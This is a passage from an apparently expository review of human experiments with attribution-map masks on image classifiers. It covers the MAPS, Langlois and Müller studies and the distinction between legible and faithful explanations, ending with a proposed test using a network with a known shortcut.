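Choosing the highest of 70 correlations exaggerates the match, as choosing the best cutoff did for pairs of networks. If the accuracies were unrelated, the highest of 70 independent correlations across 50 photographs would average about 0.34, or 0.22 if the masks overlap so much that only ten of the correlations are effectively independent. The match is probably real, but the true correlation is likely below 0.45.

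The figures from the two years measure different things. The 0.45 figure compares people with VGG-16 on the same masked images. The minimum of 0.40 in the MAPS paper compares people's accuracy on masked images with their accuracy on complete photographs. The switch to ConvNeXt therefore doesn't mean that VGG-16 did worse when the same comparison was repeated.

SmoothGrad came out best in both studies, but this is only a partial replication. In 2024, Alghetaa and colleagues used human responses to select it from ten methods. For MAPS, Muzellec and colleagues used networks to select it, then compared it only with deconvolution when testing people. Any of the ten methods ranked between those two might have done better with people.

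### Other experiments with network masks

Other researchers have also shown people images masked with network maps, but with different controls. In *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (2021), Langlois, Zhao and colleagues first measured which areas of 25 photographs matter to people. They used six measures, including eye movements, ratings of small patches, and how precisely people noticed or remembered the position of a dot. They combined these into one human map per photograph and compared it with maps from many networks and attribution methods.

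The best network map correlated at 0.71 with the human one. It came from applying guided backpropagation to AlexNet, the oldest network tested, and averaging the results over noisy copies of the image. The type of method explained 35.9% of the variation in how well maps matched people's, the network's architecture explained 25.3%, and its training data explained 1.5%.

Langlois and colleagues then tested recognition with 3,600 people, who saw masked images for 200 milliseconds and chose the words that best described them. The researchers made each masked image by multiplying a greyscale photograph by an attribution map, which darkened the less important areas. As a control, they masked photographs with maps made for other photographs.

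People recognised images better with the correct map than with a borrowed one under all three methods tested. The averaged guided backpropagation maps gave better recognition than Grad-CAM or Score-CAM, a related method. The borrowed maps served as a control, which makes this a stronger test. However, the experiment had no percentile cutoff, so some methods may have left more of the photograph bright enough to see.

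Langlois and colleagues also reversed the test by giving networks photographs masked with human maps. Again, the correct map worked better than one from another photograph. So people and networks can each use the areas that matter to the other, although this doesn't show that either relies on those areas when the whole photograph is visible.

#### Different masks for objects and scenes

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (2023), Müller, Thoß and colleagues ran three experiments comparing image segments from four sources: people's eye movements, areas people selected by hand, and two attribution methods applied to a ResNet. They measured how quickly and accurately people classified the segments, asked people to rate them, and gave the same segments to the network.

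People could easily interpret Grad-CAM's segments in indoor scenes and landscapes but not in pictures of objects. The reverse was true of XRAI, which highlights whole regions. The network's responses largely matched people's for these segments but differed for segments that came from people. The ten categories in the MAPS study are all objects, animals or faces, so its ranking of methods may not apply to scenes.

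Müller and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment by Zhang and colleagues (a different paper from *A-FMI*) that helps explain the low consistency of cut-out objects. One group of people ranked 50 segments of a scene by their importance for recognising it, and put the object first. A network's ranking included more of the surroundings. A second group, shown the segments one at a time, identified the scene from fewer of the network's segments than of those chosen by people, so people evidently use context that they don't think to select.

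Müller and colleagues report that, in a 2021 study by Lu and colleagues, people classified segments more accurately when the attribution method produced connected areas than when it produced scattered pixels. This agrees with the expectation that occlusion's blocks are easier for people to read than saliency's points. However, the results with people didn't match automated scores of how faithful the four methods were to the network, so the blocks' readability is no guide to their accuracy.

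### Legibility and faithfulness

A masked image is legible if a person can recognise the object in it, and faithful if it shows the pixels that the network used. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), a paper on language models, makes a similar distinction between plausible and faithful attributions. Agreement with human annotations shows that an attribution looks plausible to people, but it can't establish what the model relies on.

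Suppose a network labels photographs "dog" whenever it detects snow. A faithful positive masked image shows the snow, so the network still outputs "dog", but a person can't tell what the animal is. An edge detector might instead produce a mask that shows the dog's outline. A person recognises the dog immediately, but the network no longer outputs "dog" because the snow is gone. Ranking the two masks by human accuracy puts the edge detector's mask first, even though the other mask shows what the network actually uses.

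The person's failure on the faithful mask is also the most useful result, because it shows that the network is using a shortcut. Carter and colleagues' finding that networks were confident on meaningless-looking pixels is useful for the same reason. If researchers choose attribution methods by how well people respond to the masks, they will tend to discard maps that expose differences between networks and people, and keep maps that make the two seem alike.

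Muzellec and colleagues propose judging explanations by how well they align with biological data instead of by human intuition. This replaces opinion with measured behaviour, but it can still favour legible maps over faithful ones. They reduce this risk by choosing a network that matches people, ConvNeXt, and by ranking the methods on networks first. If ConvNeXt uses the same pixels as people, a faithful map of it should also be legible. But similar accuracies on complete photographs don't establish that it does, just as they don't establish that two networks use the same pixels.

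The results of Langlois and colleagues show how far the two properties can diverge. The maps that helped people most came from a form of guided backpropagation, the method that failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests, though later researchers disputed that verdict. A map that mostly traces the edges of objects would also help people, and would help them more than a map borrowed from another photograph, so the recognition experiment can't distinguish it from a map that describes AlexNet.

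Faithfulness tests can have the opposite problem, giving high scores to maps that do not come from the network. Müller and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which maps of human eye movements scored much higher for faithfulness to a network than maps from four attribution methods. They take this to mean that the network's processing was well aligned with human vision, even though the attribution methods failed to show it. Alternatively, the test may have given high scores to any map that kept the object visible.

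Testing a network with a known shortcut would help settle the matter. Researchers could train a classifier on photographs in which a small coloured patch always indicates the class, confirm that moving the patch changes the classifier's prediction, and then show the masked images to both the classifier and people. A faithful attribution method should keep the patch even when few pixels remain visible, and people who don't know the rule should do no better than chance when they see only the patch.
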